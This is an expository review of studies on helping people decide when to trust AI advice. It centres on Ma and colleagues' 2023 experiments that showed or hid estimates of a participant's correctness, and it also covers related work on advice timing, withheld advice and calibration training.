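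Language models do worse when they have to estimate how hard a question will be for people from the question alone. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's difficulty estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with students' actual results, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models agreed with one another more than with the students, so averaging several of them would not remove the error.

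*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to use language models as simulated test-takers. In one attempt, ten models consistently underestimated how hard the 1,031 questions on a Brazilian national exam were. Simulated students also vary too little, and nearly all get the easy questions right.

Underestimating a question's difficulty inflates the estimate of a person's chance of answering it correctly. A standard formula from test theory puts that chance at 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)), which is 50% when the question's difficulty equals her ability. If a language model rates such a question one unit too easy, the formula gives 73%, and the display would lead her to trust her own answer when she is as likely to be wrong as right.

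Other work tries to predict what individuals will do across many tasks. Centaur is a language model trained on data from 160 psychology experiments. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) warns that a model can forecast a participant's next response well from her earlier ones and still produce implausible behaviour when it has to act on its own. A correctness estimate needs only the forecast, so this problem matters less for someone with a record, but it is a reason not to have a model invent a record for someone who has none. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains a model to predict a person's behaviour in one experiment from her behaviour in another. The model predicted test participants' choices better than Centaur did, though its lead over Centaur was much smaller than its lead over an untrained base model. If this approach carried over to tasks with right and wrong answers, a system could estimate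 a person's accuracy on a new task from her record on an old one.

Shi and colleagues also had a language model read each question and choose between the person and the AI, using patterns that Xu and colleagues had found. For instance, people were better at spotting manipulation in conversations, and the AI was better at spotting technical threats. The language model found more of the AI's mistakes than a method based on how consistently the AI answered, but it also overruled more of the AI's correct answers. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) reports that language models and people tended to make similar errors when forecasting events and the results of social science studies. Telling the models to focus on what others may have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

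### Where the estimate is weakest

The 2023 method suits the income question because five named attributes describe everything the participant sees. An X-ray or a letter has no such list, so a person can't easily write if-then rules about it, and the system has no obvious way to measure how similar two cases are. For judging the tone of a text, Ma and colleagues suggest that people could supply keywords or example sentences instead of rules. Language models can compare texts directly, but *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) argues that their predictions about students are opaque. The person then can't read the system's model of her and correct it.

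Some people in Ma and colleagues' studies decided by intuition and could not put that intuition into rules. If asked to edit a list of rules, they may produce ones that sound sensible but do not describe how they decide. Twenty profiles may also be too few for a beginner to settle on a method.

Ma and colleagues tested only non-experts and say they don't know whether the method would work for specialists. It may not, because experts' advantage often comes from unusual cases, which a short list of rules covers badly and which have few close neighbours in the archive. The formula also pulls hardest towards 50% in these cases. Experts may also notice much that isn't in the recorded attributes, as with the doctor who has examined the patient.

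People's skills also change. Ma and colleagues froze each participant's model after the first 20 decisions, arguing that nobody learned the correct answers during the experiment. At work, a trainee's accuracy might improve from 60% to 80% in a few months while the display still showed 60%. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* tested a method of combining predictions on people whose answers were noisy or biased, and the results matched its theory in 55 of 56 comparisons. But the noise and bias were the same in the data used to fit the method and in the test, so the results don't show whether the method still works when a person's skill changes.

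Using only recent cases keeps the estimate current but makes it noisier, and is possible only if the correct answers arrive quickly. Ma and colleagues suggest borrowing an idea from software testing and having the system check the user's ability with test cases whose answers are known. A designer would need enough test cases to measure her accuracy on each kind of case, and each one takes time away from real cases.

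## What happened when both figures were shown

In the 2023 experiment, Ma and colleagues showed each participant both figures before she answered. The stranger's profile was on the left of the screen. On the right was a sentence naming which of the two, she or the AI, "might have a higher probability of making a correct decision". Below it were a gauge of her estimated correctness, a gauge of the AI's confidence and, under both, the AI's recommendation. For the salesman, with an estimate of 74% for her and 65% confidence for the AI, the sentence would have named her while the AI recommended no, and she could give either answer.

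### How the experiment worked

Ma and colleagues recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, with 60 in each of five groups. Of these, 293 finished, and the analysis covers the 289 who also passed the attention checks. All lived in the United States and had a university degree. The study took about 20 minutes, and anyone who got more than 80% right received a 50-cent bonus.

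Participants first saw how income varied with each attribute and practised on two profiles with known answers. They then judged 20 profiles alone, edited the rules that the software had fitted to their answers, and judged 20 more. The groups differed only in the help they got with this last batch. One group worked alone again, another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and a third saw the side-by-side display. For the other two groups, the software used the estimates to decide how to present the AI's advice, without showing the figures.

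Everyone judged the same 20 profiles in the last batch, in random order, and the AI was right on 14 of them. Nobody learned the correct answers along the way. Every group edited rules, so rule editing can't explain a difference between groups. The display group saw everything the confidence-only group saw, plus the sentence and the gauge with their own figure. Comparing these two groups therefore tests the combined effect of the sentence and the gauge.

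### Less than one extra right answer in twenty

| Group | People | Accuracy | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 59 | 72.1% | 14.4 |
| AI's recommendation and confidence | 59 | 72.0% | 14.4 |
| Side-by-side display | 59 | 75.8% | 15.2 |

The display group was right 3.8 percentage points more often than the confidence-only group, or about one extra right answer in every 26 profiles. Ma and colleagues report p = .078 for this gap. If the extra information made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about 8% of the time, which is above the customary 5% limit.

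The display probably helped, and the evidence for this is a little stronger than that p value suggests. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads of the scores puts the true gap between half a percentage point and seven points, or between a tenth of an answer and nearly one and a half answers on these 20 profiles. The published test is stricter, probably because it compares ranks instead of averages and may include a correction for comparing several groups.

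The display group also did better than both the AI, which scored 70%, and people working alone, who already did better than the AI. Ma and colleagues call beating both complementary performance. They concede that the improvement was not "remarkable" and attribute this to the small number of complementary cases.

We can roughly estimate how much the display could have improved people's scores. Unaided people agreed with the AI on about 80% of the 14 profiles where it was right, or about 11 profiles, and got about three of the other six right. Someone who took the right side in every disagreement would have scored about 17 out of 20. But the figures did not always favor the right side. In the earlier test with 30 people, which used the same 20 profiles, the higher of the two figures pointed to the right party in 76.4% of the complementary cases. Always following it would have given a score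 of about 15.8. The display group scored 15.2, so it made a little over half of the gain over unaided people that was possible by following the figures.

The display may have helped mainly by turning numbers into a plain hint about whom to trust. In that earlier test, the 70% confidence threshold identified the right party in 66.7% of the complementary cases. By the same arithmetic, someone who took the AI's answer whenever its confidence was above 70%, and otherwise gave her own, would have scored about 15.2, which matches the display group. That rule needs no estimate of the person's own correctness. The confidence-only group saw the figure they needed to apply it, but they scored 14.4.

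Ma and colleagues did not test the sentence and the gauges separately, so their experiment can't settle this. Settling it would require one group that saw only the sentence, one that saw only the gauges, and one whose sentence depended only on the AI's confidence. If the last group did as well as the display group, fitting rules to each person would have added nothing.

### Two confident mistakes

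Both groups accepted the AI's correct advice about equally often. People with the display agreed with wrong advice less often than people who saw only the AI's confidence, though this result again fell just short of statistical significance (p = .07). Assuming both groups accepted exactly the same share of correct advice, the whole gap in accuracy would come from the six profiles where the AI was wrong, and the display group would have agreed with wrong advice about 13 percentage points less often.

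Ma and colleagues also split the 20 profiles by whether the AI's confidence was above 70% and whether its answer was right.

| AI's confidence | AI's answer | Profiles | Display group compared with confidence-only group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Right | 8 | No significant difference |
| High | Wrong | 2 | More accurate (p = .005) |
| Low | Right | 6 | No significant difference, with accuracy already above 90% |
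| Low | Wrong | 4 | No significant difference |

The clearest gain came when the AI was confident and wrong, which is where a second figure ought to help. But the study showed everyone the same two profiles of this kind. The 59 people in the display group made 118 decisions about them, which is plenty for comparing groups of people, but two profiles are very little evidence about confident mistakes in general, however many people judge them. If most participants happened to have good rules for judging one of those two people, the display would look better at catching such mistakes than it is.

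It is also unclear why the display helped there. The AI's confidence was above 70% on both profiles, so the sentence would have favoured the participant only if her rules did very well on similar people. With neighbours at a distance of 0.5, for example, her figure would be 74% if her rules were right on eight out of ten and 82% if they were right on nine. That could have happened on these two profiles, where the AI was badly wrong. Alternatively, the display may have made people warier of the AI in general. Six of the 59 said that seeing the AI's low figures made them realise it could be wrong. But general wariness should also have led people to reject more correct advice, and Ma and colleagues found no significant increase in that.

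Ma and colleagues made nine comparisons between the display group and the confidence-only group: overall accuracy, agreement with right advice and with wrong advice, the four kinds of profile in the table, and two combinations of them. Two of the nine were below the 5% limit. One was for the pair of confident mistakes (p = .005). The other was for the eight profiles on which the AI's confidence was misleading, either high and wrong or low and right (p = .002). Those eight include the same pair, so the two results amount to one positive finding. Multiplying .005 by nine to allow for the number of tests gives .045, which is still just under 5%, so luck in who joined which group is unlikely to explain all of the difference. Luck in which profiles Ma and colleagues picked is harder to rule out.

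### How participants used the figures

After the last profile, Ma and colleagues asked the display group to describe in their own words how they had used the two figures. Two of the researchers then assigned each of the 59 people to one category based on their answers.

| What participants said they did | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Followed whichever figure was higher | 19 | 32% |
| Ignored both figures | 15 | 25% |
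| Thought again about their answer after seeing them | 10 | 17% |
| Compared them only when the AI disagreed | 9 | 15% |
| Looked at them only when unsure | 6 | 10% |

The nineteen and the nine describe nearly the same rule. Comparing the figures on every profile leads to the same answers as comparing them only in disagreements, because when a person and the AI agree, it doesn't matter whose figure is higher. Together, these 28 people (47%) said they followed whichever of the two was more likely to be correct. That fits the accuracy results, in which the whole group achieved a little over half of the gain that strict use of the figures would have brought. The fit is loose because the paper gives no separate accuracy for each of the five kinds of user, and people may misremember how they made twenty quick decisions.

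The six who looked at the display only when unsure relied on their own confidence to decide when to use it. The display therefore couldn't correct them when they were certain and wrong, though correcting such mistakes was one of the reasons for building it.

A quarter of the group ignored the figures, and about as many doubted that a system could estimate their ability. If those who ignored the figures gained nothing, the other 44 must have averaged about one more right answer in 20 to produce the group's average gain. Ma and colleagues suggest explaining more clearly how the system makes the estimate. That might win over some of the doubters, but they would also learn that the figure is based on only twenty answers and ten similar people.

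Participants did not always follow the AI when its figure was higher than theirs, even when its advice was right. Ma and colleagues think they sometimes stuck to their own wrong judgement. On profiles where the AI was right, the display group did better when the participant's own figure was higher than when the AI's was (p < .05), which surprised the researchers. This may be because a participant's figure is low when her rules fail on similar profiles, and she is likely to find those profiles hard with or without a display.

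People rated the display with both figures as more complex than the one with only the AI's confidence (p < .001). Their trust in the AI, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again did not differ significantly between the two displays.

### Agreement without a first answer

These results don't show how often the display changed participants' minds. Participants saw the figures and the recommendation together and answered once, so the study measured whether they agreed with the recommendation but not whether they switched answers.

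Comparing groups recovers part of the missing information, since people who worked alone show what participants would have answered without help, but it gives only the net effect. If agreement with wrong advice really did fall by 13 percentage points, perhaps 13 people in 100 kept a right answer they would otherwise have abandoned. Or perhaps 20 did, and seven others abandoned a right answer because their own figure looked low. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second the display harmed seven people.

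The result that Ma and colleagues list first has a similar weakness. People in the display group agreed with the AI more often when its figure was higher than their own (p < .001). This would be expected even if they ignored the figures, because a more confident AI is right more often, and unaided people agreed with 80% of its right answers but, by the arithmetic above, with fewer than half of its wrong ones. The confidence-only group had also edited rules, so the software could have calculated estimates for them without showing any. If their agreement followed the same pattern, the display would explain little of the result.

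Studies that record people's answers before and after the advice can distinguish these cases. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), participants decided whether a machine translation was good enough to share, then saw feedback on its quality and could change their decision. The study counts a change from a correct decision to an incorrect one as over-reliance. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) applies the same approach when the AI contradicts a person's first choice. When participants were wrong and the AI was right, those with experience of AI switched 47.1% of the time and those without it 51.0%. When the AI was wrong, 73.3% of inexperienced participants given a written explanation still switched.

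Collecting people's first answers also lets a study measure how advice changes their confidence. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested ways of helping people use a language model's advice on law school admission questions, and recorded their confidence before and after the advice. Across all conditions, people's confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they made the right choice (p = .02). A participant in the 2023 study said that seeing a higher figure for herself than for the AI confirmed her opinion. Without a first answer or a first confidence rating, it is impossible to tell whether such confirmation mostly supported right opinions or wrong ones.

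High agreement can hide differences in reliance among professionals too. Campagner et al. (2026) analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions. The clinicians' alignment with the AI was as high as 81%, but how appropriately they relied on it and how much it influenced them varied.

Asking for a first answer would affect how people decide, however. The nineteen people who followed the higher figure looked at the gauges before deciding whether to use their own judgement, so when the AI's figure was higher, some may never have formed an opinion to switch from. Answering first would make them think about every profile, which might by itself improve their decisions. One compromise would be to ask for a first answer on a few randomly chosen profiles. Another would be to compare people's final answers with the unaided answers predicted by the software's edited rules.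 Those rules predicted about 81% of unaided answers correctly, so the comparison would give only a rough measure of switching.

### What later work adds

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the side-by-side display by October 2026. The display also seems not to have been tested with experts, on a task other than guessing incomes, or with a language model as the AI. The evidence for it therefore comes from one 2023 study in which 59 non-experts guessed incomes for 20 profiles, with advice from a simple statistical model.

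The closest experiments let people compare their overall accuracy with an algorithm's, but gave them no estimate for each case. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, told students that an algorithm was right 70% of the time and gave them training that let them judge their own skill. In one version, the students judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting. The typical student was right about 95% of the time on the easy trials and about 52% on the hard ones, barely better than guessing. The algorithm's accuracy was 70% on both. The students used it selectively, which was the best policy.

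Using the algorithm selectively could improve accuracy far more in the dot study than in the income study. With equal numbers of easy and hard trials, a student who always trusted herself would score about 73%, and one who used the algorithm only on hard trials would score about 82%. Students could also tell fairly well which trials were hard, because they could see whether the dots had an obvious direction. Income profiles offer no such clue, so a guess about someone's income can feel equally easy whether it is right or wrong. An estimate of a person's likely correctness on each case is more useful for tasks like the income one, but it is also harder to get right.

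People do not always act on a plain statement about their own chances. Liang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Arkes and others, in which participants identified honours students from report cards using a simple rule that was right 70% of the time. The researchers told some of them that most people can't beat 70% and that those who try do a lot worse. Most participants departed from the rule anyway and scored below it. The warning was in effect a correctness estimate for the average person, and those who heard it seem to have treated it much as a quarter of the display group treated theirs. In the visual puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which 27 people rated their confidence, participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their own accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw its answers.

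Numbers may be a weak way to influence people's choices in general. In the quiz experiments of *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict switching, but explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question raised appropriate switching by 12%. The display gives no reason for either figure, so a participant who disagrees with her gauge has nothing to check it against.

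So far, the results with language models are about showing people the AI's confidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) had people judge whether sentences written by an AI were factually correct. Software that used confidence to combine people's ratings with the AI's was more accurate than either alone. When people saw the AI's verdicts and confidence scores, they relied on them too much. Showing them only search results and extracts of evidence avoided this, and gave the best results when the software combined their ratings with the AI's. The study did not show people an estimate of their own likely correctness, which Ma and colleagues intended as a way to limit over-reliance and which might have done so here.

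One of two obstacles to testing the display with a chatbot is that reliance is hard to measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a user may accept a model's argument but not follow its recommendation, which makes it hard to say whether she relied on it. For some tasks, the paper suggests measuring how much of the model's output a person adopts. Those tasks have no single right answer, so a gauge of the person's likely correctness would have nothing definite to estimate.

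The other obstacle is estimating how likely the user is to be correct. A chatbot takes questions on any subject and has neither an archive of similar solved cases nor twenty practice answers from the user, so it would have to judge from the conversation how much she knows about this particular question. *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) found language models unreliable at this, and the same model often changed its judgement when it tried again. Taking a majority vote over several attempts made the judgements more stable, but only because votes settle on the most common answer, not because the model had worked out what the user knew. Models that estimated a user's general expertise usually failed to predict her expertise on the question at hand. A user can also paste a question full of jargon from a website, and the model may then mistake her for a specialist.

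## Using the estimate without showing it

Software can also use a correctness estimate without showing it, as it did for two of the groups in the 2023 income experiment. For each profile, the software compared the participant's estimated likelihood of being correct with the AI's confidence and presented the AI's advice differently depending on which was higher.

### Why hide the figures

Ma and colleagues had two reasons for trying this. First, people often struggle to act on probabilities, especially when they are short of time or unused to mathematics, and software can compare a participant's 74% with the AI's 65% for her. Second, an exact percentage looks more certain than the estimate behind it. Her 74% on the salesman, for example, could rest on eight right answers among ten close neighbours. With seven right, it would be 66%, barely above the AI's 65%.

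Hiding the estimate does not make it more accurate. The software treats 66 against 65 exactly as it treats 90 against 55, and the participant can no longer see that 66 and 65 are nearly equal.

### Changing the order, or withholding the answer

When the participant's figure is higher, Adaptive Workflow asks for her answer first, then shows the AI's recommendation and lets her revise. When the AI's figure is higher, it shows the recommendation at once. With 74% for her and 65% for the AI, she would answer yes about the salesman, see that the AI's recommendation is no, and then decide whether to keep her answer.

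The design deliberately uses a known bias. People who see an answer early tend to anchor on it and look less hard for alternatives, which helps when the AI is more likely to be right than they are. Asking people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's makes them think for themselves, and earlier studies found that this reduces reliance on AI.

Adaptive Recommendation shows the participant an explanation of the AI's prediction on every profile, but shows the recommendation itself only when the AI's figure is higher than the participant's. The explanation comes from LIME, a common tool that estimates how much each attribute contributed to a prediction. On the salesman's profile, she would see the explanation but have to answer without the AI's "no." Ma and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people thought harder when they saw an explanation without a recommendation. However, LIME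 usually also shows which way each attribute pushed the prediction, so an attentive participant could sometimes have worked out the missing answer.

### How the hidden designs compared

The p values in this table compare each group with the people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence.

| Group | People | Accuracy | p for accuracy | p for less agreement with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
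| AI's recommendation and confidence | 59 | 72.0% | | |
| Side-by-side display | 59 | 75.8% | .078 | .07 |
| Adaptive Workflow | 56 | 76.7% | .027 | .017 |
| Adaptive Recommendation | 56 | 75.4% | .078 | below .001 |

The visible display scored between the two hidden designs, so the study does not show that hiding the figures is better. Adaptive Workflow was the only design with a statistically significant effect on accuracy at the 5% level, but it beat the visible display by just 0.9 percentage points. Judging by the spread of the scores, the true difference could be anywhere from about four points in favour of Adaptive Workflow to two points in favour of the display. An experiment would need roughly 1,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 0.9-point gap.

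The hidden designs reduced agreement with wrong advice more clearly. For Adaptive Recommendation, part of that reduction comes from how agreement was measured. When the software withheld a wrong recommendation, a participant could be counted as agreeing with it only if she made the same mistake herself.

Accuracy on the four kinds of profile shows where each design helped.

| AI's confidence | AI's answer | Profiles | Adaptive Workflow | Adaptive Recommendation |
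|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Right | 8 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| High | Wrong | 2 | More accurate (p = .022) | More accurate (p = .056) |
| Low | Right | 6 | No significant difference | Less accurate (p = .032) |
| Low | Wrong | 4 | More accurate (p = .088) | More accurate (p < .001) |

When the AI's confidence was low, Adaptive Recommendation helped if the AI was wrong but hurt if it was right. Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to distrust. Participants often could not see the AI's answer, got used to doing without it, and kept doing so when it appeared. In the exit survey, 35 of the 56 said the design made them think independently, and this group agreed with the AI least when the AI's confidence was higher.

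A simpler explanation is that when the AI was unsure, the participant's figure would often be higher than the AI's, and on those profiles she never saw the correct answer. Other results fit this better than they fit distrust. When the participant's figure was higher and the AI was right, the group did worse than people using Adaptive Workflow (p < .01) or the visible display (p < .05). When the AI's figure was higher and the AI was right, everyone saw the recommendation, and the three groups did not differ significantly. Distrust may have played some part, but the experiment does not show that it caused the loss.

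Participants found Adaptive Workflow more complex than the interface with AI confidence alone (p < .01), and there was a trend towards higher mental demand. They still found the system's estimate of their ability more acceptable than the display group did (p < .01), perhaps because they were not shown it as a percentage. Thirty of the 56 said they thought harder when they had to answer first, and 26 noticed little influence. Ma and colleagues warn that someone who has already answered may become very sure when the AI agrees, although both can be wrong.

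The study had no group in which the software randomly chose the order or which answers to withhold. Asking for a first answer on some profiles might improve decisions no matter which profiles are chosen, in which case the estimate would have added nothing.

### Systems that choose when to advise

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) did include a random group. Its 1,096 participants estimated how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. After each first estimate, a learned policy determined whether to show the participant a statistical model's risk score. Noti and Chen trained the policy on 6,250 earlier judgements by 250 other people to identify cases where the model would be closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate.

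The researchers scored each estimate by how close it came to what the defendant did, with 1 as a perfect score. People who got advice from the learned policy averaged 0.622, against 0.578 both for people who always got advice and for people who got it at random times. A second scoring rule, which penalizes large errors more, gave 0.781, 0.770 and 0.755 in the same order. Timing therefore mattered, and withholding advice at random did not help. People advised by the policy wrongly rated fewer harmless defendants as high risk than the always-advised group did (22.9% against 38.0%), but they missed more of those who went on to break the terms (51.4% against 41.8%).

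In the random group, participants who happened to get less advice were also more likely to adopt it (a correlation of −0.23), which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. This is the opposite of the distrust that Ma and colleagues suspected. But Noti and Chen's participants always answered first and got no explanation when advice was missing, so the two studies differ in too many ways to say which reaction is typical.

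The policy estimates a person's accuracy from that of earlier people who gave the same answer on a similar case, without using her own record. It will therefore give an unusually good judge advice she does not need, and will sometimes give a poor judge none when she needs it.

*The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) presents TeamRules, a system that tailors its advice to one person. It collects her unaided decisions, stated confidence and responses to advice on practice cases. From these it learns which advice to offer her and how likely she is to accept it, and it applies a penalty each time she has to reconsider her answer.

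Suppose the advice contradicts her answer and is right with probability q, and she accepts it with probability a. If the system stays silent, she is wrong with probability q. If it speaks, she is wrong with probability a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q. Speaking therefore reduces her errors by

q − [a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q] = a(2q − 1).

When all errors are equally bad, TeamRules gives advice only if this reduction exceeds the penalty for making her reconsider. Suppose the penalty equals a tenth of an error and the advice is 80% likely to be right. If she accepts such advice half the time, the gain is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.30, so the system gives it. If she accepts it one time in ten, the gain is 0.06, so the system doesn't. A person who rarely accepts advice therefore gets none on this case, even though the AI is probably right and she is probably wrong.

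TeamRules uses a doctor's past accuracy when it learns its advice, but not when it decides whether to offer it. For that decision, it calculates q only from the recorded attributes of the case, so it doesn't give her answer more weight if she is skilled. If she has noticed something decisive, she can influence the system only by stating high confidence, which lowers the predicted chance that she will accept contrary advice.

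The evidence comes from simulated decision-makers on data about heart disease, loans and staff turnover. One simulated doctor diagnosed men with 90% accuracy and women with 60%, and was 97.5% confident about both. TeamRules gave this doctor less advice than an AI that always gives advice, but corrected more of the doctor's decisions. Across the simulations, the AI that always gave advice often left people worse off if we include the burden of reconsidering, even where it was more accurate than they were. The simulations did not model people tiring of advice or taking offence when it stops.

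Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how real people react when an AI withholds advice. The 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, answering each one before advice appeared. For one group, the AI withheld advice on two of the middle four decisions and showed only a message that none was available. The other group always got advice. On the last two decisions, both groups got advice, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

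| How participants rated their own financial skill | Always advised | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The effect of withholding advice differed reliably between self-rated experts and other participants (p = .016), though the drop among the others could be due to chance. Withholding advice seems to have kept the experts willing to listen to it. When their first answer was wrong, experts who always got advice switched less often as the experiment went on, from 56.7% to 41.4%, while the rate stayed steady for experts whose advice was sometimes withheld. The researchers attribute this difference to relief from the effort of weighing each recommendation, but they estimate that this explains only about 2.3 percentage points.

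People's reactions to withheld advice depended on how skilled they thought they were, and their accuracy on first answers did not predict those reactions. A system that withholds advice based on a correctness estimate will sometimes withhold it from people who are good at the task but think they are not, and they may then give less weight to its later advice. The 2026 experiment withheld advice at random, so it can't show how often this would happen.

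### The dispute over hidden steering

Ma's group criticised its own designs a year after publishing them. *Are You Really Sure?* says the 2023 interfaces nudged people's choices, which may compromise their autonomy, and proposes helping people judge their own accuracy instead.

The objection applies most strongly to Adaptive Recommendation, which withholds an answer that the participant might have wanted. Adaptive Workflow eventually shows her everything, but it relies on her tendency to anchor. One participant admitted to more or less yielding to the AI when its answer came first. A quarter of the display group ignored the figures they saw, but people can't ignore an influence they haven't noticed. Ma and colleagues also suggest the subtler method of describing the AI as 75% likely to be right when the goal is for the participant to trust it, and as 25% likely to be wrong when it is not.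 The two descriptions carry the same information, so any effect would come from the wording alone.

Defenders of the hidden designs can reply that showing people the estimate also steers them. The 2023 display opened with a sentence saying whether the person or the AI was more likely to be correct, and about a third of the group said they simply followed the higher figure. There is also no neutral order in which to show the information, since a decision aid that always shows the AI's answer first anchors people on every case.

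People can know about an influence and still be swayed by it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that when an AI tailored its arguments to each participant's circumstances, without changing its recommendation or evidence, the share of people who reconsidered their decision rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. Participants recognised the tailoring and reported that it had influenced them more. The study tested tailored arguments, not percentages, but it gives reason to doubt that showing people a figure protects their independence.

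The reply shows that both approaches influence people, but that doesn't make them equivalent. A person can question a visible figure and discount it when she knows that the case is unusual. Participants in the 2023 study reported about the same autonomy under every design, but this is weak reassurance because people can't report a loss of control they haven't noticed.

A designer can limit how much a system steers people without showing percentages. Noti and Chen kept the model that scores risk separate from the policy that decides when to show the score, so that nobody could train the model to distort its scores to push people towards an answer. TeamRules has no such separation, because it chooses its advice partly for how persuasive it is. However, the confidence it reports is the measured accuracy of the rule behind the advice.

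A designer can also tell people the rule for when the AI will advise them. In the 2026 experiment, Wolczynski and colleagues told participants that the AI would give advice when it was likely to help, and they regard a clear explanation as a minimum requirement. Their own explanation was inaccurate because the software withheld advice at random. Participants could not detect this, so a stated rule protects people only if someone checks that the system follows it.

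Disclosure would also mean that the 2023 designs hide less. If a participant knows that the software asks for her answer first whenever it rates her above the AI, she can tell from each request which figure is higher. She gets the comparison without the percentages, which avoids false precision and still gives her something to dispute.

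## Teaching people to judge their own accuracy

The main alternative to displaying an estimate is to train people to judge when they are right, so that they can compare their own confidence with the AI's. The software then doesn't have to estimate their accuracy, and nothing steers them without their knowledge. But the training is worthwhile only if people use AI badly because they misjudge their own accuracy, and they may use it badly for other reasons.

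### Overrating oneself or underrating the AI

People may reject good AI advice because they overrate their own judgement or because they underrate the AI's, and better self-knowledge helps only with the first problem. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, separated these two causes in an online fact-checking experiment in 2024. Their 1,501 participants each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, using a slider to rate how likely each was to be true. Beside each statement they saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. They could search the web, and they learned the correct answer after each statement.

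Participants judged 73.5% of the statements correctly, about the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI. They did better than the AI when it put the chance of a statement being true at 50%, getting 62% right where the AI's estimate was no better than a guess. But they did worse than if they had followed it when it put the chance below 33% or above 69%.

Participants were also quite overconfident, even though the payment scheme rewarded honest probabilities and everyone saw the answers along the way. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false.

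To measure what this cost, Agarwal and colleagues had about 2,000 other people judge some statements without the AI's probability. Those answers showed how much people's own evidence was worth, and the researchers could then compare how people combined it with the AI's probability against the best way of combining them. A simple version of the model is

log-odds of her judgement = a × log-odds from the AI + b × log-odds from her own evidence

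The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p / (1 − p). If true and false statements are equally common and the person's and the AI's judgments are independent, an ideal judge gives the log-odds from each a weight of 1. The participants gave the AI 0.8 and themselves 1.6. In an earlier study by Agarwal and others, professional radiologists gave the AI 0.26 and themselves 0.87.

If a person's own evidence makes a statement 65% likely to be true and the AI's estimate is 30%, the weights give these judgements.

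| Judge | Weight on the AI | Weight on own evidence | Chance that the statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 44% |
| Online participant | 0.8 | 1.6 | 58% |
| Online participant, weight on own evidence corrected | 0.8 | 1 | 49% |
| Online participant, weight on the AI corrected | 1 | 1.6 | 54% |
| Radiologist | 0.26 | 0.87 | 58% |
| Radiologist, weight on own evidence corrected | 0.26 | 1 | 60% |
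| Radiologist, weight on the AI corrected | 1 | 0.87 | 42% |

The online participant answers "true" when "false" is the better answer because she treats her own 65% as if it were 73%, and correcting that is enough to change her answer. Someone with the radiologists' weights makes the same mistake for a different reason, and training her self-confidence would not fix it.

In the full model, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that correcting participants' overconfidence would raise their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and correcting their neglect of the AI would raise it by 0.1 points. Combining the evidence perfectly would add 2.2 points. The estimates assume that everyone combines evidence in the same way, and the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate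 themselves but are more open to it. If so, training people to judge their own accuracy would suit amateurs best. They did not test such training, and they found a larger gain from having the AI decide alone whenever it was confident, which raised accuracy from 72.3% to 74.9%.

The AI also changed how hard people tried. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it 100% likely to be true than when it rated it 50% likely. A person's accuracy therefore depends partly on what the AI shows her, and a record from unaided practice could overstate how well she judges when the AI's confidence is high. The measured loss was small, though. Showing the AI's probability made people's own evidence right 0.1 percentage points less often overall, and 2.7 points less often on statements that the AI rated below 25%.

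Misjudging one's own accuracy may do more harm as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how accurate people would be with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, if they responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. With web access, the newer model alone would be right on 86.4% of statements, while people who saw its probabilities would be right on 83.0%. The estimate involved no new participants, and people may respond differently to a model they know to be strong.

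### Measuring calibration error

*Are You Really Sure?* contains the most direct test of training. In 2024 Ma's group ran three experiments on the same $50,000 income question that they had used for the display. They measured how badly people judged themselves with the expected calibration error. This sorts a person's answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

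calibration error = sum over the bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |share right in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a participant reports about 60% confidence on ten profiles and gets six right, then reports about 90% on another ten and gets seven right. The gaps between her confidence and her accuracy are 0 and 20 points. Each group contains half of her answers, so her calibration error is the average of the two gaps, 10 points.

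The measure is noisy for one person. If she spreads 20 answers evenly over five bins, each bin holds only four, and even a perfectly calibrated person would have an average error of about 16 points through luck alone. The measure works better for comparing groups, where much of the luck averages out. It also doesn't measure whether people can tell their good answers from their bad ones, so someone who is right on 72% of profiles and reports 72% every time has an error of zero.

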